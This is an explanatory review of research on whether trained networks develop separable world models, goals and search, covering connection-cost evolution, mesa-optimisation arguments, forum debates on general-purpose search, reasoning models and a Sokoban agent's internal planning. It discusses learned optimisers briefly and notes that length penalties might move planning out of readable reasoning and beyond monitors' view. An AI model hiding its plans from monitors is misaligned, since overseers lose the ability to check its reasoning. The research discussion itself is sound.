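Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a possible cause of modularity that doesn't require the goal to change. They evolved networks on the retina task, where the goal was always to report whether both halves contained an object. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible images that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of their connections. Performance mattered more than cost, which entered the comparison between networks only a quarter of the time. Each condition had 50 runs, and each run evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

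| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector for each half | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

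For the last two rows, the researchers ran extra trials until each condition had 50 networks with perfect scores, and then changed the goal. Both groups therefore started out equal, but the networks evolved under a connection cost adapted faster. This is some of the best evidence that keeping a part separate makes it easier to reuse. A network could keep its two detectors and alter only the unit that combines them, although the number of generations taken to adapt doesn't show which connections changed.

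Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks across the whole range, including non-modular ones with high connection costs, which explains why selection for performance alone doesn't produce modules. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, modularity rose as cost fell. For modularity to increase, selection had to favor lower connection costs. Making mutations delete connections more often than they added them didn't have this effect, even when deletions were ten times as likely.

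The effect didn't depend on the layout of the retina. Q was still 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, and a cost on the number of connections worked much like a cost on their length. But the cost also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that required combining information from all the inputs. A fairly high Q may therefore result from the cost itself, so it isn't enough to show that a network has divided a task into its natural parts.

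In the same study, modularly varying goals did produce modular networks, which makes the Camp team's failure harder to interpret. At best, varying goals gave about as much modularity as a connection cost with a fixed goal. Their effect weakened when the goals changed too slowly, and combining the two pressures gave higher scores than either alone. Bushnaq regards the effect of connection costs as nearly confirmed. He argues that a network with a limited number of connections has to keep the most necessary ones, and that some features of the world are more closely linked than others. He doubts that this is the only cause, because some networks on computers are modular even though they have no penalty for distance between units.

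These networks had at most 15 units that computed anything, and evolution rather than gradient descent set their weights. Gradient descent, the standard way to train large networks, repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, a single measure of error. Earlier evidence from networks that learn is weaker. Clune and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan in which a bias towards short connections made a learning network more modular, but a later study did not find the same result with other learning algorithms.

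### Sparsity penalties and restricted architectures

Engineers can add a similar pressure to gradient descent by including a penalty on the weights in the loss, but only some penalties favour the tidy memory. Let the tidy memory store x and y, and let the mixed memory store (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The tidy memory needs two weights of size 1 to store the facts and two to read them back. The mixed memory needs four weights of size 0.71 at each stage. An L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights, which gives 4 for both memories, so it doesn't favour either. An L1 penalty adds their absolute sizes, which gives 4 for the tidy memory and about 5.7 for the mixed one. A penalty on the number of connections favours the tidy memory more strongly, because it has 4 connections and the mixed memory has 8.

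This comparison assumes that x and y are the facts worth separating. If the tasks instead asked only about x + y and x − y, an L1 penalty would favour neurons that stored those quantities directly. A sparsity penalty therefore leads to useful modules only when the tasks can be done with few connections between parts. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* supports a similarly limited role for sparseness. In its simulations, gene networks evolved towards one activity pattern for 2,000 generations and towards two patterns for the next 8,000. Adding the second pattern increased modularity, and both sparseness and random disturbances to the networks' starting states enlarged the increase.

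How an algorithm changes the weights may also matter. Adding a random amount to a zero weight creates a connection, but multiplying it by a random factor leaves it at zero. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) studies such rules as another source of sparse and modular structure.

Designers can also select for structure directly. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) applies structural objectives to the retina task, where the natural division is obvious, and to a walking robot, where it is unclear which division would work best or whether the robot needs one. Designers who divide an agent into a world model and a utility component face the same uncertainty and may choose the wrong boundary.

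Routing restricts the flow of information instead of penalising weights. In a mixture-of-experts network, a learned router sends each input to a few of several subnetworks, called experts. This guarantees separate groups of weights, but training still determines what each group does. For example, a router could send inputs about morning traffic to one expert and inputs about evening traffic to another, and each expert could still mix the map with preferences. Separate wiring also did not guarantee separate jobs in Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, where the modules specialised sharply only when very few connections joined them.

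Gradient descent has particular difficulty with jobs that depend on each other. Bushnaq points out that the optimiser receives only the total loss, with no separate score for each module, so if one module is right but another is badly wrong, it may change the good one to compensate. He also suggests, as an easily testable idea rather than a finding, that this difficulty could eventually favour modules. A network with 100 parameters has 4,950 pairs of parameters that might interact, and one with a million has about 500 billion. Beyond some size, the optimiser might find good solutions only by setting many of those interactions to zero.

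### The price of a clean split

Beren (2023) argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that we should not expect learned agents to divide cleanly into a world model, a planner and a reward function by default. An agent divided this way has to plan at every decision, whereas a learned policy does most of its planning during training and then produces actions directly, which is called amortised planning. This saves computation at each decision but reduces flexibility, since a policy learned for one reward function may do very badly on another.

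Suppose planning takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, while a policy takes a million units to train for one goal and one unit per decision to use. Ignoring the computation needed to learn the map, the policy takes less in total after about 1,000 decisions. For 100,000 decisions toward one goal, planning takes 100 million units and the policy takes 1.1 million. If those decisions are spread over 1,000 goals, planning still takes 100 million, but 1,000 separate policies take about a billion. Planning therefore takes less computation than learned policies unless the agent makes many decisions for each goal.

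A single policy that takes the goal as an input complicates this comparison. If the goals have enough in common that training it for all 1,000 takes 20 million units, it needs fewer units than either alternative. Training on varied goals favors sharing work between them, but the shared work could consist of habits of action or a world model.

Beren extends the argument to the world model. An agent trained only on reward learns what matters for that reward and can ignore the rest. A commuter's agent may never learn the bridge heights that a lorry driver would need. An agent able to serve every possible goal would have to learn and keep a vast amount of information that is useless for its present one. Beren sees full separation as one end of a trade-off between generality and efficiency, with humans and current deep-learning systems somewhere in between. He does not measure how steep the trade-off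 is, but says that its shape at higher levels of capability will help determine whether the future contains a few general systems or many specialised ones.

The forum version of *Orthogonality is expensive* separates two claims called orthogonality: that designers could build a highly capable system to optimise for any goal, and that a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while it runs. Beren's argument applies to the second claim, so it doesn't show that some goals are incompatible with intelligence. An agent could pursue a harmful goal very competently even if nobody could give it a different one.

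### How a goal gets into the map

End-to-end training can mix goals with world knowledge even when the network starts with separate parts. For example, a route planner might have a trainable map and a trainable cost function, and its only feedback might be whether the traveller liked the route. The motorway takes 36 minutes and the lane takes 48. The traveller dislikes the motorway's toll as much as 15 extra minutes of driving, so the motorway feels like 51 minutes and the lane is the better choice.

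Training can lead a planner to choose the lane over the toll motorway in two ways. The cost function can learn to add 15 minutes for the toll, or the map can wrongly learn that the motorway takes 51 minutes. Both planners choose the lane and receive the same feedback, so the training signal doesn't favour the accurate map. They behave differently only when someone replaces the cost function with one for an ambulance, which pays no toll. The first planner then chooses the motorway, while the second still chooses the lane and loses 12 minutes, because part of the old traveller's preference is still in its map.

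Training can mix the components because its signal passes backwards through every part that influenced the choice. Training doesn't correct errors in the world model that never change a choice, and it strengthens errors that improve the choices. A world model can also absorb preferences through its categories. An agent that always avoids toll roads might store "bad road" as a basic type and never record whether a road was slow, expensive or closed. This takes less information than a neutral description from which a separate component could work out each road's value. The planner can also absorb the preference by learning to consider toll-free routes first, which would make it slower or less reliable when tolls don't matter to the goal.

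### Many goals in one environment

If the planner is trained for the ambulance and the toll-averse traveller together, a single map that records the motorway as 51 minutes will give the ambulance the wrong route. To serve both, the shared figure has to be below 48 minutes, and the dislike of tolls has to move to a part that depends on the goal. Other goals can narrow the figure further. If the ambulance must also choose correctly between the motorway and alternatives that take 35 and 40 minutes, the figure has to lie between those two times. Training on varied goals therefore helps to separate facts from preferences, provided the goals depend on the same facts and differ in what counts as desirable.

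A network trained on several goals still doesn't have to share one map between them. It could store a separate journey time for each goal, such as 36 minutes for ambulances and 51 for toll-averse travellers, and look up the one it needs. With 1,000 roads and 20 goals, that would take 20,000 journey times, whereas one map and 20 toll penalties take 1,020 numbers. Penalising connections or tightly limiting the network's size would favour the shared map. Changing the roads throughout training would also favour it, because one correction would then serve every goal. If the network is very large, the roads are fixed and connections aren't penalised, duplication may be only a small disadvantage.

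The best experimental support for sharing comes from networks evolved under connection costs, which adapted quickly. But these networks classified images rather than choosing actions, and their two goals differed only in how to combine the same two answers. Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiment shows that accurate prediction can fail to carry over even to a closely related task. The Camp team sketched a more direct test of whether an agent would develop a replaceable goal module. An agent in a small two-dimensional world would receive varying objectives that all relied on the same navigation skills, perhaps with an added connection cost. The team also considered fixing the goal and varying what the agent had to do to achieve it. It described the plan as a vague idea that was many months away.

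Engineers can partly separate the components by training them in stages. *PWM*, a method for controlling simulated robots with different bodies, first trains a world model for many tasks on recorded data and then uses it to train policies. Each policy amortises its planning, so it can make decisions quickly. However, the designers chose this split, so the method's success would not show that a network trained end to end on the same tasks would learn the same split.

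## When training favours a reusable search process

A network that serves many goals from one shared map could still act largely by habit. Search is useful to it only if working out a response on the spot beats learning one in advance. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that search has this advantage when tasks are varied enough. They introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that runs its own search. Good results alone don't qualify a system as one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

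### A training budget spent in two places

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that performing well in an environment takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these by tuning habits in advance, or the trained network can supply them by searching when a situation comes up. In noughts and crosses, a few simple rules give perfect play, so training would not favour a network that searches. In chess and Go, the best programs of the time combined a tree search written by engineers with learned heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look.

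Their toy model gives training P bits to spend on N environments, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search process that contributes x bits whenever the network runs. It divides the remaining bits among the environments, so each one receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

In the model, training picks the x that maximises this total, with f(x) no greater than P. Training has to divide its tuning among the environments, but the search process contributes its full x bits to each one.

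Let P = 100 and f(x) = x². Increasing x slightly adds that amount to every environment and removes 2x/N times as much tuning from each. The gain and loss are equal when x = N/2, so that is the best x.

| Environments, N | Best x | Tuning per environment | Total bits | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

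At N = 20 the search process uses up the whole budget, so x stays at 10 for any larger N. With 100 environments, search still gives each environment 10 bits, whereas tuning alone would give each 1 bit.

This result depends heavily on the environments having nothing in common. If keeping a hand on the left-hand wall solves all twenty mazes, N is effectively 1 and the best x falls to 0.5. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, raised the same problem, citing GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text.

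The model also assumes that the cost of building a search process doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere, though they concede that the cost won't be completely independent of N. Another commenter doubted even this weaker claim, because special structure can make a hard problem easy. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if no path can loop back on itself. Suppose each new environment adds to the cost of the search process, so that f(x) = N × x²/10. The best x is then 5 for any N up to 40, so a greater variety of environments no longer favours more search.

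A search process may also be useless until most of it is in place. Suppose any search at all requires an initial 60, so that f(x) = 60 + x². Searching then gives fewer bits than tuning at N = 10 (6.5 against 10) and more at N = 20 (6.3 against 5). But gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it might never get through the initial 60, even when the finished search process would do better than tuning. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. They expect a learned optimiser only if a path of almost steadily improving networks leads to it.

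Critics of the paper also disputed whether difficult games need search at all. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, still plays well without its tree search. A defender of the paper estimated its strength without tree search at about International Master level and suggested that the network might do some searching internally. Another reader invented a game that seemingly can't be mastered with heuristics. Players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, a hash function scrambles the string after every turn, and the first bit after ten turns decides the winner. No pattern connects a move with the result, so a player has to follow the 1,024 possible sequences of moves. The original critic accepted this and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted being unable to define "realistic".

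### Short programs

A second argument in the paper is about program length and applies even when the task never changes. Writing down a route through a maze with 10,000 three-way junctions takes about 16,000 bits. A program that solves any maze can be far shorter. Training on a single maze might therefore produce a general maze solver if it strongly favoured short programs. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, because more of the computation would then happen in advance, during training. They expect memory to favour search, since a network that can store intermediate results has longer to finish its computation.

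They also suggest that search machinery could start out as part of a world model. People often act as optimisers, so a network that predicts people may have to reason about optimisation, and it could reuse the same machinery to make its own choices. A commenter questioned this by analogy, noting that a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesise. Arithmetic is a closer comparison because it is also a computation, but the commenter thought that reasoning about sums and doing them probably use different machinery too.

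### Taking a goal and returning a plan

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, uses the compression argument to explain why we might expect retargetable search, which accepts any goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. His example is a trip to buy groceries. A busy person first looks for a gap in the calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they choose a gap just before they go home. They settle the most restrictive part first and leave the exact route for later, instead of listing and scoring every possible trip.

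Search of this kind often breaks a problem into smaller ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a search process can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. Each is the same kind of problem with different endpoints, so the process can call itself on both. A planner with Seattle built in as its destination couldn't plan the first leg. For fifty cities, one process that takes the endpoints as inputs can replace 2,450 fixed planners, one for each ordered pair.

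The process still needs heuristics to search efficiently, and a different set for every goal would cancel much of the saving. Wentworth has two answers. One is that a network can generate heuristics by a general method, such as problem relaxation, which means dropping some constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. In a maze, it can ignore the walls. Suppose each step moves one square north, south, east or west, and a search has reached two squares, each after ten steps. One is 3 squares east and 4 north of the exit, and the other is 6 east and 9 north. Without walls, the exit would be 7 steps from the first square and 15 from the second, so a full route takes at least 17 steps through the first and at least 25 through the second. The search tries the first square next. If it finds a 21-step route that way, it never has to explore beyond the second.

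Dropping a constraint can't make the best solution longer, so these estimates never exceed the true distance, which is what A\* needs to find the shortest path. If the exit moves, the same subtraction gives new estimates.

Wentworth also answers that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar benefits from settling the time first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. If a single doorway joins the two halves of a building, every route between them passes through it, whatever the destination. A search process can therefore keep what it has learned about the doorway when its goal changes. These heuristics are a kind of world knowledge, so a network could reuse them across goals without having a fully separate planner.

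On this argument, training is more likely to find the compact arrangement because a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it. Thane Ruthenis added in a comment that agents often face situations they could not have memorised, which creates direct pressure towards general problem-solving. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this.

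### The cost of searching at run time

Ivan Vendrov had argued two days earlier, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, that looking for the shortest program is a mistake. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably among the shortest sorting programs, but it is impractically slow for all but very short lists. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. People write short programs because programmers' time is expensive, whereas gradient descent is constrained by the network's computation and memory. Vendrov describes a typical network as having at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for running a better policy directly. He thinks training might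 well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

Vendrov allows that training might still produce search in domains such as randomised mazes, where heuristics have few regularities to exploit. He also treats evolution as a special case, because a brain has to be built from a limited genome, which favours short descriptions more strongly than training does. His argument applies only to search, so a network could still pursue a goal the way a thermostat does, by comparing the present state with the desired one and acting on the difference.

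Vendrov used "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Wentworth replied that this describes only brute-force search, and that better methods work mostly without evaluating whole plans. Suppose a plan consists of ten decisions with ten options each, and only one option works for each decision. Trying whole plans could take ten billion attempts, but a planner that can settle the decisions one at a time needs at most 100. Wentworth accepts that a planner may still guess at options, as long as it first breaks the problem into small pieces.

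Vendrov wrote that the heuristic argument had moved him substantially towards expecting learned algorithms like A\*, despite their computational overhead. He accepted the argument from self-calling search only for recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves. He still rejected the compression argument, because he believed gradient descent favours small weights rather than short programs. If most of a model's parameters were free to vary, he argued, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Bushnaq replied that half the parameters being free would already make a solution much easier to find, and that he had unpublished mathematical hints that small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent. They did not settle whether gradient descent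 favours short programs, and the case for retargetable search in ordinary networks rests heavily on that question.

Part of the dispute is about what the word "search" means. Vendrov finds it strange to apply the word to Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a system of linear equations without comparing candidate answers. Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition may include such methods, unless its requirement that search handle a broad range of goals excludes them. For reuse, the range of goals a process can handle matters more than the number of candidates it compares, since a network could evaluate thousands of routes to one built-in destination and still be unable to find a route to any other.

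### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren avoids some of this difficulty in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* by asking when the optimisation happens. A direct optimiser works out a solution to each problem it faces, while an amortised optimiser uses a mapping from problems to solutions that it learned in training. Many strong systems fall between these extremes. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used learned estimates of good moves and positions to guide an explicit tree search.

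Learned habits can greatly reduce how much a direct optimiser has to search. A chess player who considers all 30 legal moves at each turn faces 810,000 sequences when looking four moves ahead. If habit narrows each choice to three moves, only 81 sequences remain. The player still searches among these, but cannot find a good move that habit has wrongly excluded, however carefully they calculate.

A system's position on this spectrum affects how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. With more computation, a direct optimiser can find plans unlike anything it has done before. An amortised optimiser depends on how well its learned mapping generalises, and Beren expects its behaviour to stay closer to its past behaviour. He thinks advanced systems will probably be hybrids that lean towards amortisation, though he says he is highly uncertain. The two kinds of optimiser can also behave alike. AlphaZero's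 policy network learns to imitate the results of a tree search, so Vendrov suspects that the network might fail on new problems in ways similar to the search, even if it does no searching itself.

### What each view predicts inside a network

If Wentworth is right, a network trained on varied problems should contain some representation of the goal and a process that turns it into a plan. Replacing the goal should produce a competent plan for the new one, and a proposal to make models safer by retargeting their search relies on this. Since the process calls itself, subgoals should be in a form it can also accept as goals. More computation should usually lead to better plans.

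In a bundle of heuristics, by contrast, researchers would find many connections from features of the situation to particular actions, with no single place to insert a new goal. Changing one connection would alter behaviour only in the situations that trigger it, and extra computation steps would help little. Sokoban puzzles vary and offer few shortcuts, so they belong to the kind of domain that Vendrov had set aside as an exception. Researchers later found a planning algorithm in recurrent networks trained on Sokoban, which is evidence for search in that kind of domain but weaker evidence about networks trained on text.

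Failing to find a familiar tree search in a network would not be strong evidence that the network relies on heuristics. *Searching for Search*, a post from November 2022, warns that there are probably many more search algorithms than the usual examples suggest, and that researchers have very little idea which ones networks learn.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026) examines how far language models plan within a single pass, before they have written any reasoning. It counts a model as planning only if the model represents a future word or concept internally and this representation causes the model to produce it. The paper tests five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. This shows that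 larger models can prepare for a later word, but it doesn't establish that they search, because a model could retrieve "accountant" from memory without comparing alternatives.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models on planning problems of one fixed depth, with feedback only on the final goal. Each extra level of depth required one more repetition of the same internal computation. The models found deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but fell well short of networks trained on a graded curriculum, where even small networks had learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single pass. The comparison suggests that networks can carry out these computations, but that gradient descent often fails to find them when feedback is given only on the final answer.

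### Models that reason at length

Vendrov's argument assumes a fixed amount of computation for each output. Since late 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning to train language models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token, a word or part of a word, requires another pass through the network, and later passes can read what earlier ones wrote. On Vendrov's figure of 50 steps per pass, a model that writes 2,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 sequential steps. The model can also use the text as memory and return to a subproblem, so it now has, outside the network, the kind of loop that Vendrov found lacking in transformers. Beren had already described written chains of thought as a basic form of direct optimisation.

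This makes search more practical but doesn't prove that training produces it. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) looks for signs of search in the written reasoning of four early models of this kind: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Qwen's QwQ. The researchers found models that checked their work, abandoned bad steps and returned to earlier ones. They also found steps that didn't follow from the ones before and frequent returns to the same point. In one case, Gemini went back to the start after a mistaken check. An efficient search process would avoid much of this repetition.

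Reinforcement learning may also strengthen abilities the model already had. Researchers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, so it can match a much more reliable model on pass@100. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites findings that base models, which have not had this training, equal or beat the trained versions on such measures. These findings are evidence against the hypothesis that the training teaches models new search algorithms, and the paper describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

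A model's abilities before reinforcement learning seem to affect how much it gains from the training. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), models that could already backtrack discovered new strategies during reinforcement learning, while models that didn't backtrack made limited or mixed gains. Researchers can also teach backtracking directly. The method in *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to detect when a line of reasoning is going badly and return to an earlier state, and to avoid backtracking on easy problems, so the model also learns when to search.

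If a model does search in its written reasoning, its weights needn't contain an isolated planner. The same network may suggest a step, judge it and decide whether to go back, using the text to connect these tasks. Changing the prompt can give the whole system a new goal, and making the model answer immediately can remove most of this search. By the functional test, the written reasoning is therefore closer to a removable part than anything these experiments identify inside the network. However, removing it may also disrupt other work that the model does in its written reasoning.

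Further training can turn search back into learned heuristics. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes Searchformer, a network that first learned to imitate the steps of A\* on Sokoban puzzles and then to solve them in fewer steps. The survey also covers methods that limit how much computation a model spends on reasoning. A penalty on long reasoning works like the time penalty that Hubinger and colleagues considered, and should favour heuristics learned in training. It could also lead models to plan within single forward passes, where people who monitor their written reasoning can't read the plans.

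## How a Sokoban-playing network plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of planning inside a trained network, in this case a small agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The researchers worked out much of the agent's planning method from its weights as well as its activations. They found plans, part of a model of how boxes move, and a way of choosing between routes, but these are not in three separate parts of the network.

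Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor. The player walks up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free, but the player can't pull a box or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. The agent earns 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

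The agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory consists of channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. Small grids of weights, called kernels, update each square from the squares around it, and the same kernels apply everywhere on the board. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers with 32 channels each and runs all three layers three times per move, for nine layers of computation in a row. An encoder feeds the picture of the board into every layer, and a final block turns the last layer's memory into a move and an estimate of future reward.

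The agent had no built-in simulator or planning routine, and its training was model-free, lasting two billion steps on 900,000 levels. Its architecture helps because its memory is laid out like the board, which suits a planner that builds routes square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that other architectures might learn a different algorithm.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent's behaviour had already suggested planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) showed the network the opening position six extra times before letting it move, and its success rate rose by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with this help, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it played without the help.

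Near the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Letting the network process the opening position six extra times removed about 75% of the circles that would have begun in the first five steps. The researchers also trained versions of the agent that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these stood still for many of the steps they would otherwise have spent circling. Training had apparently taught the agent to accept penalties in exchange for more computation.

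A commenter on *Pacing outside the box*, a post about this work from the research organisation FAR AI, asked whether the network used the extra time to plan or just to extract more complex features from the position, as a deeper network would. A linear probe on the network's memory could predict which way a box would leave a given square with over 90% accuracy, even 50 steps in advance. The planned routes also grew faster during circles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 at the same point in other games. So the network was extending a plan, but the probe couldn't show how it did this.

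### Building a route from both ends

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that individual channels contain the plan, so it can be read without a probe. In a box-right channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels: 20 for the movements of boxes, 10 for the agent's own movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight pick out the next action, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

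Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps from about 10 to 50. This lets the network plan two different moves from the same square. If one box has to move right from the square first and another has to move down from it later, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first box has gone. The move then passes to a short-term channel.

Here is a level small enough to trace by hand, where A is the agent, B the box, T the target and W a wall:

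```
W W W W W W
W A . . . W
W . B . . W
W W . W . W
W W . W T W
W W W W W W
```

The box can go right or down, but the way down is a dead end. In simplified form, the mechanisms in the 2025 paper would handle the level like this:

1. Encoder kernels start the routes. They activate the box-right and box-down channels at the box. They also activate the box-down channel on the square above the target, since a push down from there would put the box on it.
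2. Extension kernels lengthen the routes one square at a time. From the box, one route spreads right and another spreads down. From the target, a third spreads backwards up the right-hand column. Weaker kernels handle turns, so this third route can bend left at the top of the column and join the one coming from the box.
3. The walls around the dead end produce negative activations in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these back along the downward route, just as they carry positive ones, and the route fades.
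4. At the box, right and down compete. Kernels between the short-term channels make each direction suppress the others on the same square, so the stronger one soon stands alone. Here that is right, because the downward route has faded.

Other kernels copy the pushes into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. These channels also build a route from the agent to the box. The agent then steps down, pushes the box right twice, walks up and right, and pushes the box down twice. The total reward for these seven steps is 1 + 10 − 0.7 = 10.3. The agent can start walking before the plan is complete because the network keeps updating the plan at every step.

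The third step is a form of backtracking, which Taufeeque and colleagues observed on a 20 × 20 level. The route growing back from the target first continued straight, because the kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns. When it hit a wall, negative activation spread back to the last junction, and the other branch grew from there until it met the route from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

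The researchers also built a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared in the channels at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within the first two steps. After they zeroed the kernels between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

### Tests of the description

To test whether the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current observation. On medium-difficulty levels, erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from erasing the 37 other channels.

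By this test, the path channels have a distinct function, but they are not sharply separated from the other channels. They make up over 60% of the channels and appear in all three layers, and the other channels matter too. The method also removes only what a channel carries from one step to the next. A network that has lost its stored plan can start a new one from the current position, which may be why it still solves some levels.

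In a second test, the researchers edited the channels to change the agent's next action. They tried this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with those from edits based on the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled across the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
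| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels score highest, but their scores are weak evidence of planning because these channels come just before the output. The 86.3% for box-movement channels is better evidence, because those channels hold moves well in advance. Agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moments when it was. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes score lower because they also rely on channels that only correlate with the plan. For box movements, though, the channels' lead over the probe is within the margins of error.

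Another experiment tested the backtracking mechanism on 512 levels, at moments when part of a route suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure counts less against the mechanism because short-term channels also carry negative activations from the competition between directions.

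Larger boards tested the extension kernels. The network solved the backtracking level at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40, because the activations faded as the route grew. Scaling up the kernels that update the memory let it solve the 40 × 40 version. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but 1.2 is probably correct, because the appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

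A simplified calculation shows why the scaling factor matters. If each extension keeps 85% of the previous square's activation, only 9% is left after 15 squares. Scaling by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, so the route survives. Scaling by 1.4 raises it to 119%, so the activation grows about fourteenfold over 15 squares, and the negative signals from walls may no longer remove a bad route. The network's final block accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so to run the network on large boards, the researchers replaced that block with a small probe that chooses the same action 77.9% of the time.

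The description also holds for other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. They found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each network and similar extension kernels in all four. The competition between directions was clear in most of them, but not all. In the main network, this competition had formed after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training.

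The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent's starting point by one square can also change which plan it follows, for no apparent reason.

### Where the world model, values and search are

The extension kernels contain part of a world model. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and negative activations rule out pushes into walls. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore claim to have found some components of a transition model in an agent trained without one.

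The kernels that contain the rule for how boxes move also do much of the searching, by lengthening and pruning routes. If the rule changed so that every push moved a box two squares, these kernels would have to change too. In a route planner, by contrast, an engineer could edit the map and leave the search routine alone. The layout of each Sokoban level is easier to separate from the search because it enters through the encoder, so the network can plan around a new arrangement of walls without any change to its weights.

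The path activations partly act as values. In reinforcement learning, a Q function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state. The path activations resemble a Q function because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the strongest direction at a square determines where the box goes. But a true Q function would also give a longer route to the same target a lower value, because each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and the path activations don't track length in this way.

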